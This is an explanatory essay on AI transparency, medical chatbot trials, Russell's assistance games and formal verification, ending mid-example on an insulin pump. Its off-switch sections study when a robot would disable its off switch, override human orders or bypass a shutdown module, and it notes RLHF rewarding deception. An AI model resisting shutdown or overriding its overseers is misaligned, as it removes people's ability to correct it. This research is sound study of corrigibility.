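# Transparency institutions for AI and whether AI systems can be shown to be beneficial

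## What transparency, proof and benefit mean for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions, write software and screen job applicants. The companies that build them, the governments that regulate them and the researchers who study them mostly agree that AI should be transparent and should benefit people. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that transparency is the most widely cited principle in AI ethics. There is much less agreement on what would show that a particular system is transparent or beneficial.

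People who try to show that an AI system is beneficial can prove mathematically that it meets a precise requirement, publish information about it, let outsiders inspect it, or measure what happens to the people who use it. People can use each of these four methods to answer a different question, but the differences are hard to see unless "transparent" and "beneficial" are defined precisely.

A chatbot that answers patients' questions is a good test case for both words. Such chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. They are already widely used. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing the medical advice they give, cites a 2026 poll by the health-research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

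### The model, the company and the use

Transparency means that outsiders can get accurate information about an AI system, the company that makes it, or its use. For a chatbot for patients, information about the model covers its training data, size and test scores. Information about the company covers who approved the release, what staff found in their own tests, and whether the company trains the next version on patients' conversations. Information about use covers who uses the chatbot, what they ask, which hidden instructions shape its replies, and what patients do afterwards.

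Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave US adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Among patients who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those with a structured chatbot felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Full documentation of the model would not have revealed that gap, because all three chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that users do not see.

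Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) generalise the point in *Transparency as Answerability*. A rejected job applicant who asks why is asking about the whole hiring process, including its criteria and the competing candidates, and the accuracy of one scoring model does not answer that question. They propose that a system is transparent to somebody to the degree that its structure can answer that person's legitimate questions. On this view, calling a system transparent makes little sense without naming an audience. A patient wants to know whether to trust the chatbot's advice tonight, while a regulator wants to know how often it misses emergencies. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the person can understand the answer, which is a large omission for patients.

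Openness is narrower than transparency. It means publicly releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's replies. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and test it. But the weights come with no record of what the company's staff learned in testing or how customers use the product, so a company can be open and still provide little transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' disclosures out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential developers that release weights, averaged 30, though two other open developers averaged 81.

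Interpretability means understanding which computations inside a model produced a given answer. Many writers treat it as part of transparency. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) defines a lack of model transparency as both poor documentation and a lack of insight into the model's inner workings. Official texts differ. According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act call for users to be able to interpret a system's output, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes interpretability, traceability and documentation under transparency.

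The confusion matters because the two problems need very different remedies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, groups together Citigroup's complaint that most developers do not disclose their training data and Mastercard's complaint that users cannot trace the logic of an inscrutable model's decision. A developer could address the first immediately by publishing a list of sources. It may be unable to address the second, because its own engineers may not know how the model reached its decision, and finding out takes research. Software that generates explanations after the fact does not necessarily solve this problem, because, as Brännström and colleagues point out, such an explanation can satisfy its reader without matching the process that led to the decision.

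### Four blanks in the word "beneficial"

The claim "This chatbot benefits patients" is incomplete. No evidence can confirm or refute it until someone specifies what the chatbot is compared with, which patients the claim covers, over what period, and how benefit is measured.

Several randomised trials from 2026 fill them in different ways. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had patients at two hospitals in western China talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested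 a primary-care chatbot with residents of 11 Chinese provinces. The Google trial of appointment preparation is a fourth.

| Trial | Compared with what | For whom | Over what period | By which measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Any method people use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge | UK adults judging invented cases | No follow-up | Naming a relevant condition; choosing the right level of care | Worse on conditions; no significant difference on care |
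| Tao and colleagues | No chatbot | 2,069 hospital patients and carers | Day of the visit | Length of consultation; ease of communication | 28.7% shorter; rating 16% higher |
| Tan and colleagues | A plainer chatbot on the same model | 802 US adults | Straight after the chat, with a small follow-up at 14 days | Feeling prepared | 73.8% against 57.0% |
| Li and colleagues | The same chatbot without short training videos | 2,113 urban and rural residents | The consultation itself | Score for awareness of one's health needs | 2.95 against 2.34 |

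Whether a trial shows that an AI system is beneficial depends partly on what the system is compared with. Google's structured chatbot beat a plainer one, but everyone in that trial prepared with a chatbot, so a sheet of paper with good questions on it might still work better than either version. In the British trial, the control group could search the web instead, and had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. (The three models in that trial date from 2024, and current ones may do better.) Li and colleagues could not set up a usual-care group because primary-care doctors were too scarce and were reluctant to record their routine practice. Their result therefore provides evidence about the training videos but very little about the chatbot. For a villager with no doctor in reach, the fair comparison may be no consultation of any kind, and a chatbot much worse than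 a doctor could still be a clear gain. Researchers are also studying the controls themselves, and *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* is the protocol for a review of them.

Whether a system is beneficial also depends on whose outcomes are counted. Doctors who took part in the Chinese hospital trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, against 24.8 for comparable colleagues outside it, which is a gain for the hospital, but their patients waited about 34 minutes, much the same as other patients. Patients as a whole found their doctors significantly more attentive after using the chatbot, but high-income patients did not. In the primary-care trial, the videos raised awareness scores by 0.73 in towns and 0.53 in the countryside, so a programme for underserved communities helped both groups but left the rural one further behind. A full account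 would also include effects on people who never used the chatbot, which economists call spillovers. The social benefit of a system is its net effect on everyone affected, and calculating it requires someone to weigh the gains and losses of different people.

The trials are weakest on period, since no outcome in the table measures a patient's health months later. A chatbot might advise a man with worsening asthma to see a doctor within a day or two. Ten minutes later, he might feel reassured and give the chatbot a high rating. If his breathing failed overnight, a survey the next morning would give the opposite result. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health chatbot gave this kind of advice in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack that needed emergency care.

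The result also depends on the measure. In the British trial, chatbots did worse than web search for naming conditions but no differently for deciding what to do. Tan and colleagues had both doctors and patients rate the chatbots, and found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings. Conversations that impressed the doctors did not reliably leave patients feeling ready, so a company might choose a different chatbot depending on whose ratings it used.

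### Safety and benefit

Showing that a system is safe requires evidence of how often and how badly it causes harm, while showing that it is beneficial requires evidence that outcomes are better than they would have been without it. A chatbot that sent every patient to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless for identifying who needs care.

The test of ChatGPT Health produced safety evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short cases, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the replies with three physicians' judgement of how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the chatbot under-triaged, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the case required. The figure is alarming, but it rests on only two medical situations, asthma and a complication of diabetes. In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the chatbot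 under-triaged none of 128. Neither number shows whether the chatbot is beneficial, because the test had no comparison group of people deciding without it. In the British trial, the control group also tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were, so a chatbot that misses emergencies could still do better or worse than the judgement it replaces.

Reassuring safety evidence has the same limit. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The tools may be harmless, or few of the studies may have been able to detect such an event. Neither would show that patients got better care. In one of the reviewed studies, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, and correct advice does not help people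 who don't follow it. Safety and benefit also differed in the Google trial, where doctors rated medical safety as similarly high for every version of the chatbot, but patients' sense of preparation differed by nearly 17 percentage points.

Safety findings also apply only to the model version tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on respiratory questions and found that under-triage ranged from 4.7% of responses for ChatGPT-5.5 to 13.3% for Grok 4.1. These rates are lower than those in the ChatGPT Health test, but the cases were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that models have improved.

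### From a claim to public trust

People can trust a chatbot for no good reason. One participant in the British trial explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Well-founded public trust requires six connected things: a fully specified claim, evidence that bears on that claim, outside access to the evidence, a checker with the skill and independence to test it, an audience that can understand the result, and a consequence if the claim turns out to be false.

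Suppose a company claims that its chatbot helps people at home work out what is wrong with them. It releases all its test data, hires an independent auditor, explains the findings in plain language and promises to withdraw the product if the figures don't hold up. But its evidence comes from giving the model complete case descriptions. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, models tested this way named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Users also often dropped correct suggestions from the model. So even if the auditor confirmed the company's test score, publishing it would mislead the public about how well the chatbot helps people at home.

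Better evidence is possible but expensive to collect. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on symptom-checking apps, concludes that written cases and samples of patients from clinics are not sufficient. It recommends that researchers recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they arise, along with any care they seek.

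The remaining links can fail just as completely. If the company keeps its prompts and model version secret, nobody can repeat the test. Tan and colleagues published their full prompts and registered their trial, which gives outsiders much of the access they need. However, every author worked at Google Research, the developer's laboratory. This is not evidence of error, but someone else still needs to check the results.

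Current transparency practices seem to serve users of AI less well than the people who build it or work on policy. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. They found that 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The sample came from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is consistent with the complaint that engineers write most documentation for other engineers.

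Findings also need to have consequences. ChatGPT Health had already reached millions of users when the independent test appeared, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that such tools should first have to demonstrate their safety in emergencies to outsiders. If no regulator, buyer or court acts on a finding and the company chooses not to, patients with asthma will keep getting the same advice.

### What each way of showing can answer

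A proof can show that a system always meets its specification, given certain assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and formal verification is mathematical proof that the system, as modelled, meets it. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a suicide-prevention line, but it appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases about suicidal thoughts. Engineers might prove that the banner appears whenever the software's detector flags a message, but they could not prove that the detector flags every message from a person at risk, because nobody has a precise specification of such a message. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a more ambitious use for proof, which he calls provably beneficial AI. He means machines whose design provably serves human preferences under stated assumptions.

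Disclosure is information that a developer or user of AI releases to the public or privately to an authority. Outsiders can learn from it what a company did and what it knows, such as whether its staff had noticed the missing banners. They often have no other source for such facts, but a disclosure alone does not prove that the company's account is true.

In an audit, a party other than the developer checks whether an AI system or company meets a stated standard or law. Auditors often depend on evaluators, the people or organisations that test a model's capabilities, risks or behaviour. An audit's result is only as useful as the standard it applies. With a standard of 60%, the rough pass mark for medical licensing questions, the chatbots in the British trial would mostly have passed, including on topics where they scored above 80% but fewer than 20% of their users got the answer right.

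Measuring outcomes shows whether people ended up better off than they would have been without the system. It is the only one of the four methods that addresses benefit directly, but it is slow, and its results apply only to the system and places studied. The Chinese hospital trial established that a particular chatbot shortened consultations for patients at two hospitals. It would take another study to find out whether the next version would do the same, or whether those patients were healthier a year later.

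## Provably beneficial AI and the mathematics of assistance games

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wants proof to do more than confirm that software meets its specification, because he thinks the danger lies in the specification. Engineers usually give an AI system an objective and let it find the actions that best achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable system does more harm because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

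Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they want. King Midas made this kind of mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up some dirt does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Patching the reward fixes only the failures that somebody has already thought of. If the designers reward a clean floor instead, for example, the robot might do best by locking the family out of the room.

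In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles for building machines. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. "Preferences" here covers everything a person cares about, including how the distant future goes.

This proposal relies mainly on the machine being uncertain about its objective, so that it can treat a person's objection as evidence. If it were certain, it would have nothing to learn from the objection. A proof that the machine is beneficial would show that the person it serves should expect to do at least as well with it as without it, judged by her own preferences. The value of such a proof depends on its assumptions.

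### One goal that only the human knows

Russell and his colleagues formalised the principles as the assistance game, which they first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Its two players are a human and a robot, where "robot" covers any AI system. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, each player's actions, and a parameter, θ (theta), that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of θ. In every round both players act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. The robot's task is to maximise its expected total reward over the game.

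In an assistance game, the robot shares a person's reward without taking on her tastes. If it sees that she has coffee every morning, it gets coffee for her. A robot that copied her goals would instead try to get coffee for itself.

Both players gain when the robot knows more about θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programs in either motive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human moves first and makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she acted as though she were working alone, she would make two paperclips and score 1.04. The robot would infer that she likes paperclips and make 90 of them, adding 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she scores only 1, but the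 robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, adding 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

A robot can therefore go wrong by assuming that people behave as if it were not there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a robot can remain unsure of a person's goal after watching her act perfectly, because the same action can be best for two different goals. For example, people fill the kettle first whether they are making tea or coffee, so a robot that initially considers tea and coffee equally likely learns nothing from seeing this. A person who knows that the robot is watching can show that she wants coffee by reaching for the coffee jar first.

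### Why the robot leaves its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if nobody designed it to value its own survival. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether making the machine uncertain about its goal removes that reason.

In their game the robot is considering a single action. Let U be what the action is worth to the human, positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

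- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The expected value is E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human lets it go ahead if U is positive and turns the robot off if U is negative, so she ends up with U or 0, whichever is larger. The expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

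The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents by turning the robot off when U is −10.

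The argument applies a well-known result in decision theory, that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision. The robot can learn whether U is positive or negative from whether the human switches it off, but only because her choice depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot built this way would protect itself against lightning but still let the human switch it off.

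### Humans who press the wrong button

Real people make mistakes, which changes the calculation. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, so that she lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one through with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, still well above the 2 that the robot gets by acting. The two are equal at e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot calculates that disabling the switch is better for her.

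The threshold depends on the robot's confidence that the action is good. In the table, only this confidence varies, and the stakes stay at +10 and −10.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

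With these stakes, the threshold always equals the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong. The robot defers to the human as long as it expects her to be wrong less often than that, and overrides her if it expects her to be wrong more often. Its incentive to keep the off switch therefore shrinks as it learns, so a better-informed robot may be harder to turn off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some overriding as correct. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, the toddler does not, and a big red off switch on the back seat would make the journey more dangerous. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next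 best option is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, and π′(U) is its slope, which is steep if her choices respond strongly to what the action is worth. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second is the expected loss from her interventions if they were unrelated to the action's worth. The robot defers when the first term is larger.

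Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many possible actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because an overconfident robot has less reason to let a fallible human stop it, while a very unsure one is too inefficient to be worth having.

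The game also makes the human's decision about the switch the robot's only source of information, whereas a real machine would have others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself whether to continue.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns a human's preferences from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human sometimes errs, a robot that works out what she wants and acts on that does better for her than one that follows her orders literally, but only by disobeying some of them. Over time, it follows an order only when that order was the best one available.

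The result creates a practical difficulty for an outsider, because a robot that correctly overrides a mistaken order and a robot that wrongly overrides a sensible one both disobey. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the robot's model of the human is accurate, which the theorem assumes.

### Robots that are sure of the wrong thing

In the worked example, suppose the robot is certain that U is +10 but the truth is −10. Then, as in the last row of the table, the robot expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect human and to lose by deferring to anyone else. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret that as a mistake. More evidence won't help, because a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes.

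Milli and colleagues simulated a milder version. Their robot had to learn how much weight a human gave to each of several features of an action, such as its speed or cost. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, it disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. When the model included extra features that did not matter to the human, the robot became more obedient and still did better than the one that always followed orders. They therefore recommend that designers who are unsure what people care about err on the side of including extra features.

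They also propose a check in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and tests whether its own model would have led it to follow them. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot obeys every order from then on. In the simulation, this check recovered much of the loss from missing features and barely reduced performance when the model was right.

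Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such remedies do not go far enough. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The robot has a one in ten chance of containing a programming error that flips a sign, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with the error takes the risky option whatever anyone tells it. The error and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, and the resulting average loss of 2.5 is enough to cancel everything the game could otherwise earn.

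Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command to stop. If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey the command, the human can again expect a positive result, 0.9 in Carey's example. But if the robot can also take a route where nobody can give the command, the faulty version takes it and the expected loss returns. Carey's games use a sign error in the reward, and he notes that they could be trivially changed so that a wrong prior produces the same failures.

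None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which requires the robot to have correct beliefs about what the human might want, given the evidence. Carey objects that this requirement defeats the purpose of an off switch. People want one in case the rest of the design fails, but the theorem guarantees a working one only if the prior and the reward function have no serious errors.

Defenders can answer that designers should give the robot a prior broad enough to include the truth, as Milli and colleagues in effect advise. Carey replies that no computer can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values, so engineers will use shortcuts, and any shortcut can leave out what matters. He also gives a counterexample to the trial period, in which a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it means to perform either. During the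 trial, the robot sees the human choose what it takes to be a single action every time, and predicts this perfectly. It passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

The counterexample proves that the check can fail, though not that it would fail often, and a robot that is unsure of its goal still seems safer than one that is sure of a wrong goal. Carey proposes combining the two approaches by adding a small, simple shutdown module to a robot that learns human values. The module's code would be short enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and he thinks the design is feasible. The hard part is ensuring that the rest of the robot has no reason to remove or bypass the module. He tried compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch carried a small penalty,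 but failed when avoiding it brought even a trivial benefit.

### Playing well enough to help

Even a robot with the right prior has to work out what to do, which long looked impractical for anything but toy problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game can be treated as a single decision problem with hidden information, in which the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. Neither result guaranteed that a human and an assistant who start without a common language would learn to cooperate in a reasonable time.

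In July 2026 a Berkeley group that includes Russell published such a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her actions earn reward directly and also help the assistant learn what she wants.

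The authors measure success by what they call assistance regret. They look back over all T rounds and find the best fixed pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the assistant. Regret is a fraction α of what that pair would have earned, minus what the players actually earned:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward earned).

Their algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 (here e is the constant 2.718, not the error rate). Regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of available actions, this shortfall is about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows only as roughly √T, and the average shortfall is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

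In the long run, the pair earns at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. An example shows where the 63% comes from. A person has a set of buttons and many different needs. The assistant sees only which button she presses, so with three buttons it can give at most three different responses. The best plan is to choose the responses that together meet the most needs. A computer could try every combination for three buttons, but with 30 buttons and 100 possible responses there are 10⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

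The problem has diminishing returns, because a new response adds less when the others already cover most needs. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and they have fast methods for such problems that always reach at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapted one of these methods and made the human's side change strategy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to catch up.

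They then proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, unless RP = NP. That would mean a fast method using random choices could solve every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost no computer scientist believes that RP = NP. The proof relies on the classic problem of choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on this problem is as hard as any problem in NP, and a fast algorithm that beat 1 − 1/e at assistance games would also beat it on Feige's problem. The limit applies to the hardest games, and many real tasks may have extra structure that lets an assistant do much better.

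The guarantee requires conditions that would be difficult to meet in practice. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, recomputing a joint plan from her past preferences and carrying out her part of it, which no patient talking to a medical chatbot will do. The assistant also has to observe the reward after every round, but a chatbot that tells a man with asthma to see a doctor tomorrow usually receives no information about how he got through the night.

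The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before the game begins, so preferences can vary from round to round but can't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop this assumption and let an adversary choose each preference after seeing the history of play. In some games, the adversary can always find a preference that the human and the assistant have at most an even chance of communicating. If the human has only two signals in such a game, the players' average reward per round is at least a sixth of the maximum below that of the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they play.

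The result is a worst case, since people's tastes are not chosen to thwart their assistants. But an assistant that recommends films or gives advice may well change what its user wants, and the theorem gives no assurance if it does. Preferences that conflict between people or change over a lifetime raise further problems, because these games have only one human, whose wishes define success.

### Building houses in Minecraft

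*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) leaves the guarantees aside and examines whether an assistance game can produce a useful assistant at all. The experiment used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human player sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the design by watching her build. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments.

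A standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, failed. The assistant didn't know the design, so it usually put blocks in the wrong place, lost points, and learned to build almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. This made it slightly more useful, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. This is a small case of the problem Russell started from, in which a reasonable-looking change to the objective gives a machine a reason to work against the person it is supposed to help.

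In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next. A search procedure similar to those in chess and Go programs then uses those predictions to plan the assistant's actions. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, a human expert, and an assistant that had learned by imitating expert helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. It often removed the remaining misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two.

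The project also tested the assumption that people act rationally by comparing several models of how humans play. Models that assumed players pursued their goal efficiently predicted real players' moves badly, and assistants trained with these models performed worst. The best assistants trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. Practical assistance games therefore seem to need data about how people actually behave, whereas an idealised human is enough for the off-switch proof.

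Minecraft is also an easier setting than most of real life, because the blueprint specifies exactly what the human wants and the researchers could score every block as right or wrong. The experiment measured only helpfulness. It included no off switch, and AssistanceZero finds approximate solutions, so its success does not show that the assistant would accept correction as the theorem describes.

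### Language models trained another way

Companies generally train chatbots in three stages rather than by solving assistance games. A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to produce replies that people rate highly.

The off-switch proof's guarantee does not extend to a model trained with RLHF. The proof concerns a machine that maximises what is actually good for a person and treats her reactions as evidence about it, whereas RLHF rewards the reactions themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people sometimes rate unhelpful answers highly, so the training can encourage deception. It also gives the model little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants, since raters judge one reply at a time and a clarifying question rarely looks like the best reply. A chatbot may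 still ask good questions and stop when somebody tells it to, but people would know that from testing it and would have no theorem to rely on in untested situations.

The difference could matter for medical chatbots like those in the British trial, whose users often left out necessary information. Rewarding a model for solving the user's real problem by the end of the conversation would encourage it to ask about missing symptoms.

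In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues sketched, for future work, how to train a language model through assistance games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would no longer be rewarded for fooling the simulated user, because the judge would know what the user wanted.

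The judge is the weak point of the plan because its verdict becomes the assistant's objective. If the judge is wrong about what counts as solving a medical problem, the assistant will learn to satisfy the judge even when that harms the patient. Hidden tests work well for judging code because programmers can often write down what correct code must do. To judge advice to a man who can't breathe properly, somebody would first have to specify the right outcome, and Russell's approach began from the observation that people are bad at doing that.

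## Formal verification of AI systems and the limits of a proof

Engineers who use formal verification write down what they require of a system, such as a limit on how far a patient's blood sugar may fall, so they don't need a machine that learns what people want. They then prove that the system meets the requirement in every situation their model allows, whereas a test covers only the situations somebody tries. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

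The group, which includes Russell, argues that AI in safety-critical uses should face standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. It calls its proposal "guaranteed safe AI".

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

One of the proposal's three parts is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to predict the result of each possible action in enough detail to express the requirement. Without a world model, engineers can prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than two units at a time, but they can't prove anything about the patient's blood.

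The world model also has to represent what its makers don't know. Sometimes they can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Where they can't, as with much human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

The specification states which effects are acceptable. It can be absolute or set a maximum probability of harm. The group thinks society should ideally choose the level of risk by collective deliberation. The verifier then supplies a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or a proven upper limit on the chance of failure. The world model, specification and verifier can each be more or less rigorous.

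| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what each action would do | A simulator trained on data that nobody can interpret | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | A precise statement of acceptable effects | The intuitions of a panel of judges | A formal statement of everything people want |
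| Verifier | A guarantee that holds in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the chance of a model error grows with the number of steps. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. With ε at one in a thousand, the proof guarantees only a 75% chance of a safe day and a 13% chance of a safe week. Many errors in the model would do no harm, so the pump may be much safer than the proof guarantees.

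### A valid proof and a harmed patient

An invented insulin pump shows how a correct proof can fail a patient. The specification is that her blood glucose must stay above 70 milligrams per decilitre, because lower levels can leave her confused or unconscious. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50, and nothing else changes it. The controller aims for 100, so when her glucose g is above 100 it gives (g − 100)/50 units. The model then predicts a final level of

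g − 50 × (g − 100)/50 = 100.

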